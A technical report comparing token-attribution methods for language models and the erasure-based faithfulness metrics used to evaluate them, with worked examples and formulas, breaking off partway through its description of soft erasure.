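# Comparing token-attribution methods for language models with soft necessity and sufficiency scores

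## Token attribution, faithfulness, and scores for necessity and sufficiency

A token-attribution method scores each word or word piece in a language model's input by how much it mattered to a particular output. The scores are often shown as a heat map over the text. The many existing methods can produce conflicting heat maps for the same model and sentence, so researchers have built tests to evaluate them. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposed two of these tests, soft normalised necessity and soft normalised sufficiency. They are based on older tests that delete whole words, and take nearly all of their method from them, including the formulas, the normalisation and the comparison with random numbers.

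### Tokens, embeddings and predictions

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model looks up an embedding for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and all its later computation is arithmetic on these embeddings. An experimenter can therefore remove part of a token's information by setting some of the numbers in its embedding to zero, instead of deleting the whole token.

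An encoder classifier, such as a BERT model fine-tuned to sort film reviews into positive and negative, processes the whole text at once and outputs a probability for each class. There is one prediction to explain, and *Inseq* (2023), which presents a software library for attribution in text generators, describes its attribution as a single step with one score per input token. A decoder-only generator, such as a GPT model, instead gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A ten-token answer takes ten predictions, and each needs its own attribution over the prompt and the tokens generated so far.

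The formulas below use the probability of one predicted class, which suits classifiers. For generative models, *ReAGent* (2024) instead compares whole next-token distributions using the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

### Faithful is not the same as plausible

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept confusing the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a predicted risk of reoffending, and warned that a convincing but wrong explanation of the prediction may be the worst case.

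They also explained why watching people use the explanations does not show whether the explanations are faithful. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust the model when punctuation is highlighted, and their decisions would improve even though every highlighted token was picked at random.

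Something similar can happen without anyone intending it. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained sentiment classifiers with a penalty for top-layer attention weights that departed from words humans had marked. Attention weights control how the model mixes information between tokens. Agreement between these weights and the human marks rose from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100. For DecompX, an attribution method that traces contributions through all the layers, agreement with the human marks went from 58.5 to 58.4, and for another multi-layer method it rose only from 59.0 to 64.5. The top-layer attention weights had become a far more plausible explanation, though the model still used much the same words.

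An attribution for a linear model can be checked against the right answer, because multiplying each input by its weight gives that input's exact contribution. A deep network has no such readout, and if people could see what it relied on, they would not need attributions. Human highlights are not a substitute, because they record what a person would have relied on, and explanations of wrong predictions must be testable too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as something researchers can only assess through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and calls validation an open problem. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) likewise notes that there are multiple metrics but no unified framework for evaluating them.

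The proxies for faithfulness can contradict each other. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares four attribution methods on the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". One test counts how many top-ranked tokens must be removed before the predicted class changes. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text, ranked first on this test but last on the sufficiency test. Word omission, which scores a token by the drop in probability when it alone is removed, had the opposite result. A faithfulness score is therefore evidence about faithfulness under one test, and following Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree seems the only workable way to use such a score.

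### Hard erasure

If a heat map highlights the words that mattered, removing them should change the model's output, and keeping only those words should leave it unchanged. Hard erasure tests this directly by taking the top-scoring tokens as the rationale and removing or keeping each one entirely.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced the common form of this check in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence. They turned attribution scores into a rationale by taking the top *k* tokens, where *k* is the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. They called the drop in probability after removing these tokens "comprehensiveness". This report calls it the necessity score, and Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) also interpret it as necessity in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. The abbreviation NC, for normalised comprehensiveness, comes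 from the older name.

In ERASER, sufficiency is the probability lost when only the rationale stays, so a low value is good. Carton and colleagues flipped it so that high is good for both scores, and they cut off negative differences at zero. Write p(full) for the model's probability of the class it predicted on the whole text, p(kept) for its probability of the same class given only the rationale, and p(removed) for that probability given everything except the rationale. Then:

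S = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(kept))

C = max(0, p(full) − p(removed))

Necessity and sufficiency scores both run from 0 to 1. Neither is easy to interpret alone, because a model also makes a prediction when given empty text. Carton and colleagues found an example among Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. Annotators had marked nothing in a friendly comment, since it contained no attack. The classifier also predicted "no attack" for empty input, so the empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency and 0 for necessity.

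Their repair was to measure both scores against what the model does with no information. Carton and colleagues used an empty input for this. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, used a zeroed-out sequence, and Zhao and Aletras kept that choice. This is the zero baseline. With p(zero) for the model's probability of the predicted class on it:

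S(0) = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(zero))

NS = (S − S(0)) / (1 − S(0))

NC = C / (1 − S(0))

Suppose a two-class sentiment model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on a full review and 0.50 on the zero baseline. The probability is 0.80 when only the rationale is kept and 0.60 when it is removed.

- Sufficiency before normalising is S = 1 − (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.90.
- The zero baseline gives S(0) = 1 − (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.60.
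- Hence NS = (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75.
- Necessity before normalising is C = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and NC = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

The full text raises the model's probability by 0.40 compared with no text. The rationale alone raises it by 0.30, and removing the rationale from the full text lowers it by 0.30, so the sufficiency and necessity scores are both 0.75. The two scores can differ, and a later section explains why.

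NS can be unreliable when its denominator, p(full) − p(zero), is tiny, as it can be for a class that the model favours by default. A small change in the output can then produce a large score. If the zero baseline gives the class as high a probability as the full text does, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. NS can also be negative: if the rationale in the example had left a probability of only 0.40, below the zero baseline, NS would be −0.25. Carton and colleagues also clip the final ratios to the range from 0 to 1, whereas the formulas in Zhao and Aletras contain only the inner clip.

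The inner clip loses information too. If removing the rationale raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.95, the clipped score is 0, the same as if the probability had not changed. DeYoung and colleagues, who did not clip, would record −0.05, and they noted that a negative value is odd if the rationale was the reason for the prediction. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, take absolute differences when they test attributions for a RoBERTa-based model that rates how goal-directed a text is, so they would record +0.05 in the rationale's favour. Because these rules give different scores for the same change, scores from papers that use different rules don't belong in one ranking.

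### Averaging over rationale lengths

Nobody has a principled way to choose how long a rationale should be, and the choice can change the result. Researchers usually try several lengths and average the scores, a procedure called Area Over the Perturbation Curve (AOPC). DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and Zhao and Aletras used the same five for their hard scores. Some of these lengths mean little on short texts, since even 5% of an 18-word film-review snippet is less than one word.

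AOPC has a ceiling that depends on the model. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, showed this with two toy linear models where the true attributions are known. Each has four inputs, all set to 1, and each outputs 1.0. Model A weights them 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. Model B weights them 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Remove the inputs one at a time, most important first, and average the drop after each step:

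- Model A drops by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average necessity of 0.75.
- Model B drops by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average necessity of 0.90.

Both attributions are exactly right, and Model B scores better only because it relies on fewer inputs. The zero baseline doesn't correct for this, because both toy models output 0 when every input is 0, so the denominator is 1 for each. Edin and colleagues tested real classifiers on one dataset and found that the highest reachable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A raw score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. For a single input to a single model, the highest reachable score is the same for every method, so it doesn't affect how the methods rank on that input. Comparisons between models are much less reliable, and Edin and colleagues counted eleven studies at leading venues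 that had made them.

### The random baseline

A score has no fixed meaning, so it needs a baseline for comparison. The natural choice is to assign each token a random number, without using the model, and run the same test on this random attribution. Removing half of a text usually changes the prediction whichever half is removed, and the random baseline shows how much of the score comes from that alone.

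DeYoung and colleagues reported such a baseline, averaged over ten runs, alongside attention, simple gradients (how sharply the output responds to small changes in each embedding) and LIME. The table gives their unclipped AOPC scores on film reviews, fact-checking claims (FEVER) and pairs of sentences where one may follow from or contradict the other (e-SNLI). A good method should score high on necessity and, in this older form, low on sufficiency.

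| Attribution | Film reviews: necessity | Film reviews: sufficiency | FEVER: necessity | FEVER: sufficiency | e-SNLI: necessity | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

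On FEVER, attention scores almost the same as random numbers, and on e-SNLI its sufficiency is worse than random. Without the random baseline in the last row, 0.122 would look like a decent result. Plausibility and faithfulness also differ on the film reviews, where attention agreed best with the human highlights (0.417 on a measure of ranking agreement, against 0.280 for LIME) but LIME did better on both erasure scores.

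Chan and colleagues applied the same idea to the tests of faithfulness. They cannot say which attribution is truly faithful, but a random attribution is very likely less faithful than one computed from the model, so a sound test should usually score the computed one higher.

A random attribution is a much weaker baseline than random search, though the two are easy to confuse. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) used random search, which draws many random token sets, tries each on the model and keeps whichever scores best. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points out of 100. This result shows how well blind search can optimise the score, but it does not mean that LIME is worse than a random attribution.

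### Two complaints about erasing whole tokens

One of Zhao and Aletras's two objections to hard erasure is that it treats all the selected tokens alike. In their toy example, two attribution methods both rank "like" and "movie" as the top two tokens, but with different scores and in a different order. Removing both words gives the two methods the same result. Averaging over rationale lengths recovers some of the order, because a one-word rationale would separate the methods, but it cannot recover the sizes of the scores. A method that scores two tokens 0.9 and 0.1 produces the same rationale at every length as one that scores them 0.51 and 0.49, though the scores imply very different things about the model.

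The other objection is that erasure produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. When 80% of a review's words are gone, the model's output may be a poor guide to how it handled the original. Hase and colleagues gave the most careful version of this argument. They held that, for a given trained model, removing the words clearly causes the change in output, so they rejected the common complaint that one can't separate the effect of lost information from that of strange input. Their concern was that the change may not reflect what the model learned from data, which is what people expect an attribution to show. For example, a BERT model might be trained to classify single words by sentiment. Replacing the word with BERT's mask token turns every test input into the same lone mask, which the model never saw during that training. Its output then depends largely on accidents such as the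 random starting weights, and so does any score computed from it.

The method of removing tokens also matters. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets, removed random tokens in five ways and measured accuracy, reasoning that inputs less like the training data would lower it more. Substituting the mask token or hiding the tokens from the attention mechanism reduced accuracy the least. On film-review sentences, setting embeddings to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than substituting the mask token did. This result is relevant to the zero baseline, which consists of zeroed embeddings.

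They then trained further models on ordinary texts mixed with heavily erased ones, so that erased inputs were no longer strange. Accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 points on average, but the erasure scores changed far more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the necessity of the rationales from random search fell from 55.78 to 31.62. Some of that fall could reflect a real change in what the retrained models rely on. Still, the 24-point gap is larger than most of the differences between attribution methods in the table above, which suggests that a good part of a hard score comes from the strangeness of the erased text. Zhao and Aletras proposed soft erasure to address both complaints. It zeroes a random share of each token's embedding according to the token's attribution score, though it still erases with zeros.

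## How the attribution methods compute a score for each token

Soft erasure takes its probabilities from the attribution scores, so it depends on both the sizes and the order of the scores. Attribution methods differ in both. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind the methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1). They say many such differences arise because each method is defined to measure something slightly different.

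The methods also differ in the access to the model they need. A forward pass runs the model from input to output, so anyone who can query the model can run one. A backward pass works back through the same calculations to compute gradients, and it requires the model's weights. Attention-based methods need the model's internal attention weights but no gradients.

Every method explains a single number, written f(x) below. For a classifier, this is the probability of the predicted class or its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, take gradients of the logit and describe this as standard practice. An answer from a text generator has many tokens, so Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average the log-probabilities of all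 ℓ tokens in the answer:

f(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σ log p(answer token t | prompt x, earlier answer tokens)

Some commercial services return only text, without log-probabilities. For these services, Monteiro Paes and colleagues rerun the model on altered prompts and measure how similar each new answer is to the original. Some of these similarity measures gave attributions close to those from log-probabilities.

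### A two-word example

Suppose the text is "really good" and each word has an embedding of just one number, r for "really" and g for "good". Each number is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is erased. An invented sentiment model outputs

f(r, g) = 8g − 4g² + 3r²g

The output is 0 for the erased text, 0 for "really" alone, 4 for "good" alone and 7 for both words. "Really" has no effect by itself but adds 3 when "good" is present, so the two words interact. The part 8g − 4g² rises steeply at first and is flat at g = 1, much as a real network's output can level off. An attribution method has to divide the 7 points between the words, and there is no obvious way to divide the 3 points that need both.

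### Input×Gradient

The gradient of f with respect to an embedding number is the rate at which the output changes when that number moves slightly. Input×Gradient multiplies this rate by the number itself:

score of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

This takes one forward and one backward pass, and for a linear model it gives the exact contributions. In the example, ∂f/∂r = 6rg and ∂f/∂g = 8 − 8g + 3r². Both words are present, so r = g = 1 and the scores are 6 for "really" and 3 for "good". The ranking looks wrong, because "good" alone produces an output of 4 and "really" alone produces 0.

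The part of the function that contributes the first 4 points is saturated, or flat, at g = 1, so its gradient there is zero and "good" gets no credit for those points. Sarpong and Commey give a simpler example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Reducing x from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 0.993, but Input×Gradient gives x a score of only 0.034.

A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, and Input×Gradient produces a score for each of them. The experimenter must combine these into one score per token, usually by adding them or by taking their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). The choice can change which token ranks higher. Suppose one token has element scores of 0.6 and −0.5, and another has 0.3 and 0.2. The second token ranks higher by sum (0.5 against 0.1), but the first ranks higher by norm (0.78 against 0.36). Only the sum shows whether a token pushed the output up or down,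 because a norm is never negative. The same choice arises for every method that scores embedding elements, and a paper that reports "Input×Gradient" results without stating which option it used describes the method incompletely.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients (IG) deals with saturation by measuring the gradient along a whole path instead of only at the end. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The path is a straight line from a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of information, to the real input x:

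IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

At α = 0 the model receives the baseline embeddings, at α = 1 the embeddings of the real text, and in between a blend of the two. For text, the 2017 paper suggests using zero embeddings as the baseline.

With that baseline, both r and g equal α along the path in the example. The gradient for "really" is 6α², which averages 2 over the path. The gradient for "good" is 8 − 8α + 3α², which averages 5. IG therefore scores "really" at 2 and "good" at 5. "Good" scores higher than it did under Input×Gradient because IG includes the large gradients early in the path.

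The two scores add up to 7, which equals f(x) − f(x′). This property, called completeness, holds for every differentiable model because adding up the gradients along a path gives the change in f between its ends.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a language model. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) writes out the usual approximation, which averages the gradient at m equally spaced points:

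IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/m × Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

With m = 1 and a zero baseline, IG is the same as Input×Gradient. We can use completeness to check whether m is large enough. In the example, the scores should sum to 7, and they sum to 9 with one step, 7.07 with ten and 7.01 with fifty. Sarpong and Commey say IG typically uses 20 to 300 steps. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so IG can take hundreds of times as much computation as Input×Gradient.

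The choice of baseline affects the result more than the number of steps does. If the baseline in the example keeps "really" and erases only "good", the output still rises from 0 to 7 along the path, but "really" now scores 0 and "good" scores 7. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the IG formula into two factors, the distance between the input and the baseline and the accumulated gradients. "Really" scores 0 because the first factor is zero for any embedding number that equals its baseline value, however strongly the model relies on that number.

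Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as possible baselines for language models. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which changing from a zero baseline to an average one reversed the sign of most scores for the same model and input. Because the two baselines define different comparisons, they don't consider the reversal an error, but they do consider it a failure not to state the baseline.

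If f is the probability of the predicted class, IG with a zero baseline divides p(full) − p(zero) among the tokens. The same difference is the denominator of the normalised soft scores. IG and the soft scores then share a definition of a missing word, which may give IG an advantage over methods that delete words or replace them with a mask.

The blended embeddings along the path don't correspond to any real words, so some of the gradients come from inputs the model was never trained on. Bau Lab's notes describe a 2024 variant, Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, that uses a path closer to the embeddings of real words.

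DeepLift compares each neuron's activation on the text with its activation on a reference input, without computing gradients along a path between the two inputs. Zhao and Aletras use zero embeddings as the reference. DeepLift needs about as much computation as Input×Gradient.

### Occlusion

Occlusion is the word omission of the previous section, and researchers also call it leave-one-out:

score of token i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

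Erasure scores each token by how much the model's output drops when that token is removed. It needs only the model's outputs and takes n + 1 forward passes for a text of n tokens. For example, if the output for the full text is 7, and erasing "really" lowers it to 4 while erasing "good" lowers it to 0, the scores are 3 and 7. They add up to 10 rather than 7 because both scores include the 3 points that the words produce together.

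Redundant words cause the opposite problem. Zhou and Shah give the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where removing any one adjective hardly changes the prediction because the other two remain. Occlusion would therefore score all three near zero, even though the prediction depends on them as a group.

Like hard erasure, occlusion gives the model unnatural input, whether the experimenter deletes the token, masks it or zeroes its embedding. Some methods, including ReAGent, therefore replace the token with plausible alternative words.

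### The Shapley value

Occlusion tests each token only against the full text. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members, tests it against every possible subset of the other tokens. Start with an empty text, add the tokens back in a random order, and record how much the output rises when token i arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise over all orders. In the usual notation, S is a subset of the tokens without i and |S| is its size:

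φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The factor with the factorials is the probability that exactly the tokens in S come before i in a random order.

The two tokens in the example can be added in either order. "Really" adds 0 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, for an average of 1.5. "Good" adds 4 if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, for an average of 5.5.

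| Method | "really" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 5.5 | 7 |

All four calculations are correct. IG and the Shapley value both divide the 7 points exactly, and they differ only over the 3 points from the interaction. The Shapley value depends only on the outputs with each word fully present or fully absent, so it splits those points evenly. IG depends on how the function behaves between those extremes, where r is squared and g is not, so it gives 2 points to "really" and 1 to "good". Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share choices such as the baseline and the definition of a missing feature, and that it otherwise reflects those choices.

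The computation needed for the exact Shapley value doubles with every added token. An 18-word film-review sentence has 262,144 subsets, and Sarpong and Commey say the exact method is practical only up to about 20 features. For longer texts, the value can be estimated by averaging over a random sample of token orders instead of all of them.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that when a generator picks tokens at random, the same subset of a prompt can produce a different answer each time the calculation needs it. The terms that should cancel no longer do, so the scores need not add up to the total. Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it makes them add up again. Naudot and colleagues also tried calculating Shapley values within a window that slides along the prompt. A window of one feature is the same as occlusion, and a window as long as the prompt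 gives the full Shapley value.

Like IG, the Shapley value depends on what replaces an absent token. The replacement can be a fixed filler, a random draw, or an average over texts that would plausibly contain the remaining words. These options agree only when the features are independent, so they give different scores for sentences, whose words depend on one another.

### KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP

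The two common approximations with SHAP in their names work very differently. KernelSHAP needs only the model's outputs. It runs the model on M texts with randomly chosen tokens missing, and then fits a linear model in which each token adds a fixed amount when it is present. A text that keeps k of the n tokens has the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. The weights favour texts that are nearly empty or nearly complete. With ten tokens, a text that keeps just one has 70 times the weight of a text that keeps five. The fit must also match the outputs for the empty text and the full text exactly.

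When every subset is included, the fitted amounts are the exact Shapley values. In the example, the two scores must add up to 7. The only other texts are "really" alone, with output 0, and "good" alone, with output 4, and they have equal weight. The best fit minimises (φ_really − 0)² + (φ_good − 4)², which gives the Shapley values φ_really = 1.5 and φ_good = 5.5.

In practice M is far smaller than the number of subsets, so the scores vary with the random sample. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) compared attributions for a DistilBERT sentiment classifier and saw noticeable variation between runs of KernelSHAP but very little between runs of IG. He counted IG's consistency in its favour. This consistency is a practical advantage, but it isn't evidence that IG's scores are faithful, because IG involves no random sampling.

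GradientSHAP picks a random baseline x′ from a set of reference inputs and a random point on the line from x′ to x, computes (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ at that point, and averages the results over many draws. Each draw takes a forward and a backward pass. The result is an average of IG over several baselines, so it depends less on any one of them.

If the zero baseline is the only reference input in the example, GradientSHAP converges to IG's scores of 2 and 5 as the number of samples grows, but KernelSHAP converges to 1.5 and 5.5, so the two methods are not interchangeable. They are related because IG corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for quantities that can increase gradually instead of being only present or absent.

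### LIME

LIME, which the previous section introduced briefly, also fits a linear model to the outputs for altered texts. The procedure is:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random set of words missing.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight π(z) that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present in the copy and 0 if it isn't.

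The fit minimises the following sum, usually with a penalty that favours a small number of non-zero coefficients:

Σ π(z) × [f(copy z) − w₀ − Σ wᵢzᵢ]²

The coefficient wᵢ is the score of word i. KernelSHAP is a special case of this procedure with particular weights, no penalty, and an exact match for the empty and full texts.

LIME's weights and samples affect the scores as well as their precision. If the copies in the example include only the full text and the two texts with one word missing, the fit gives 3 and 7, the same as occlusion. If the empty text is included too and all four texts have equal weight, the scores are 1.5 and 5.5, the same as the Shapley values. This fit is off by 0.75 on each of the four texts because a linear model cannot represent the interaction between the two words. A large error suggests that the coefficients describe the language model poorly, whichever weights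 produced them.

By default, LIME uses thousands of copies however long the text is. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider this too much computation for large language models, so their version, C-LIME, uses only 5 or 10 copies per unit of text. A unit can be a paragraph, sentence, phrase or word. C-LIME starts with large units and subdivides only the most important ones. It also limits how many units can be missing at once, which keeps the copies closer to the original. Ordinary LIME can remove any number of words, so many of its copies are barely readable fragments.

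### Attention, rollout and Value Zeroing

Each layer of a transformer, the network design behind BERT and GPT, updates each token's representation by mixing in information from other tokens. The layer turns the representation of each token j into a value vector vⱼ. The update at position i is a weighted sum of these vectors, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where the attention weights aᵢⱼ are at least 0 and add up to 1. Several attention heads in each layer do this in parallel, each with its own weights.

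Raw attention uses the attention weights directly as attribution scores. It takes the row of weights at the position that makes the prediction, which is the special classification token at the start of the text for BERT and the last token for a generator. These weights are usually averaged over the heads. A variant, last-layer attention, uses only the final layer. Both need a single forward pass.

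An attention weight alone does not measure how much information a token contributed. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 makes a contribution of length 0.06, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 makes one of length 0.2. Raw attention ranks the second token far lower, even though it contributes more than three times as much. Sarpong and Commey also cite evidence that very different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction. Some researchers multiply each weight by its gradient to account for its effect on the output, which requires a backward pass. Zhao and Aletras include this version as "scaled attention".

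Last-layer attention has an additional problem. By the final layer, the representation at the position of "good" contains information from the whole sentence, so a high weight on that position does not mean that the word "good" mattered. Attention rollout tries to trace the mixing back to the original tokens. Each layer also has a residual connection, which adds a token's old representation to the update. Rollout represents it by adding the identity matrix I to the layer's attention matrix A and halving the result, so that each row still adds up to 1. It then multiplies the matrices for all L layers, with later layers on the left:

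R = ½(A_L + I) × … × ½(A₂ + I) × ½(A₁ + I)

Take a generator with two layers and a two-token prompt. The first token can attend only to itself. The second attends to the two tokens with weights 0.8 and 0.2 in the first layer, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the second. Adding the identity and halving turns these rows into (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8). The rollout scores at the second position are then:

- First token: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52
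- Second token: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

Last-layer attention ranks the second token higher, 0.6 against 0.4, and rollout reverses the order.

This example also shows that rollout favours earlier tokens in generators. The first token never receives anything from the second, so each extra layer can only move credit towards the first. If the second token keeps 0.8 of its own row in every layer, its score after 32 layers is 0.8³², or less than 0.001, however the model uses the word. Rollout also shares raw attention's basic fault of leaving the value vectors out of the formula.

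Kancharla found that rollout on DistilBERT often favoured the classification token, punctuation and common function words over words that express sentiment, and he treated this as a sign that rollout is less reliable. A model may well rely on punctuation, so this finding mainly concerns whether the scores look plausible to people, and the flaws in rollout's formula are a better reason to doubt the method.

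Value Zeroing accounts for the value vectors as well as the attention weights. It sets the value vector of token j to zero in one layer, keeps the attention weights fixed, and recomputes the layer's output. The score is the cosine distance (a measure of the difference in direction) between the old and new representations at position i. Repeating this for every token gives a matrix for each layer, and the experimenter can average these matrices or multiply them together as in rollout. Because each test recomputes only one layer, the whole procedure takes about as much compute as n forward passes. Value Zeroing doesn't delete any words, so the text stays natural. However, it measures changes in internal representations, and a large change there may have little effect on the final prediction.

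### Access and cost

The table gives the approximate cost of explaining one number for a text of n tokens. M is the number of random samples.

| Method | Access needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | Gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| GradientSHAP | Gradients | M forward and backward passes |
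| Occlusion | Outputs | n + 1 forward passes |
| Exact Shapley value | Outputs | 2ⁿ forward passes |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs | M forward passes |
| LIME | Outputs | M forward passes, thousands by default |
| Raw attention, rollout | Attention weights | 1 forward pass |
| Value Zeroing | Internal vectors | About n forward passes |

To attribute each token of a ten-token answer separately, gradient methods need roughly ten times as many backward passes as they need for a single token. Occlusion does not need extra forward passes for each answer token if the experimenter alters only the prompt, because a single pass over the altered prompt and the original answer gives the probabilities of all ten answer tokens.

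### Converting scores to the range from 0 to 1

Soft erasure treats each score as a probability. In Zhao and Aletras's formulas, a token with score a keeps each number in its embedding with probability a in the sufficiency test and 1 − a in the necessity test. All the scores in the four pairs for "really good" exceed 1, so none can be used directly. Scores can also be negative, when a token counts against the predicted class. The experimenter must therefore convert the scores to values between 0 and 1, which can be done in several ways.

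Suppose a classifier labels a review positive, and an attribution method scores "great" at 3, "film" at 0.5 and "slow" at −2. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score from each score and divides the result by the range. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the final values add up to 1.

| Conversion | "great" | "film" | "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
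| Absolute value, divided by the largest | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Min-max | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Softmax | 0.918 | 0.075 | 0.006 |

Taking absolute values treats "slow" as important because its effect was strong, even though it was negative. The sufficiency test then keeps about two-thirds of the embedding of "slow", which will tend to pull the prediction away from positive. With min-max scaling, the test erases "slow" completely and keeps half of "film", a word with almost no effect. The attribution method gave the same three scores in both cases, but its sufficiency score could easily differ. Absolute values can also distort the necessity test, which erases much of "slow" along with "great". Erasing "slow" may cancel part of the fall in probability that the test is meant to measure.

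Min-max scaling always gives the lowest-scoring token a 0 and the highest-scoring token a 1. For the two-word text "really good", the scores from IG, occlusion and the Shapley value therefore all become 0 and 1, which removes the differences in size that soft erasure was designed to use. Dividing by the largest score instead would preserve those differences, and "really" would get 0.40 from IG, 0.43 from occlusion and 0.27 from the Shapley value.

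The result of softmax depends on the scale of the model's output. Softmax turns IG's scores of 2 and 5 into 0.05 and 0.95, but if the output were ten times smaller, the scores would be 0.2 and 0.5, and softmax would turn them into 0.43 and 0.57. Switching from logits to probabilities can have this effect. In a two-class model, Input×Gradient scores for the probability p equal those for the gap between the two logits multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so softmax would make the scores for a very confident prediction almost equal. Min-max scaling and division by the largest score cancel the factor out. Hard erasure avoids these problems because it uses only the tokens' ranking by score. Min-max scaling and softmax preserve that ranking, but taking absolute values can change it.

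Softmax also makes the average score depend on the length of the text, because the scores must add up to 1. In a text of 300 tokens the average is 1/300, so the sufficiency test keeps about 0.3% of the embedding numbers and the necessity test erases about 0.3%. The same is true of raw attention weights, which already add up to 1. A random attribution with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an average of 0.5. On a long text, the sufficiency test therefore erases almost all of the input for raw attention but only about half of it for the random baseline.

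## Soft scores tested on fine-tuned text classifiers

Soft erasure removes part of every token instead of removing a few tokens entirely. In 2023, Zhao and Aletras tested two scores that use it, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for necessity, on four text classifiers. Other researchers later adapted the scores to text generators.

### Soft erasure

Let xᵢ be the embedding of token i and aᵢ its attribution score, already converted to the range from 0 to 1. For each number in the embedding, the experimenter flips a biased coin that gives 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, and multiplies the number by the result:

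x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, where each element of eᵢ is 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. The sufficiency test uses q = aᵢ, so important tokens keep most of their numbers, while the necessity test uses q = 1 − aᵢ, so they lose most of them.

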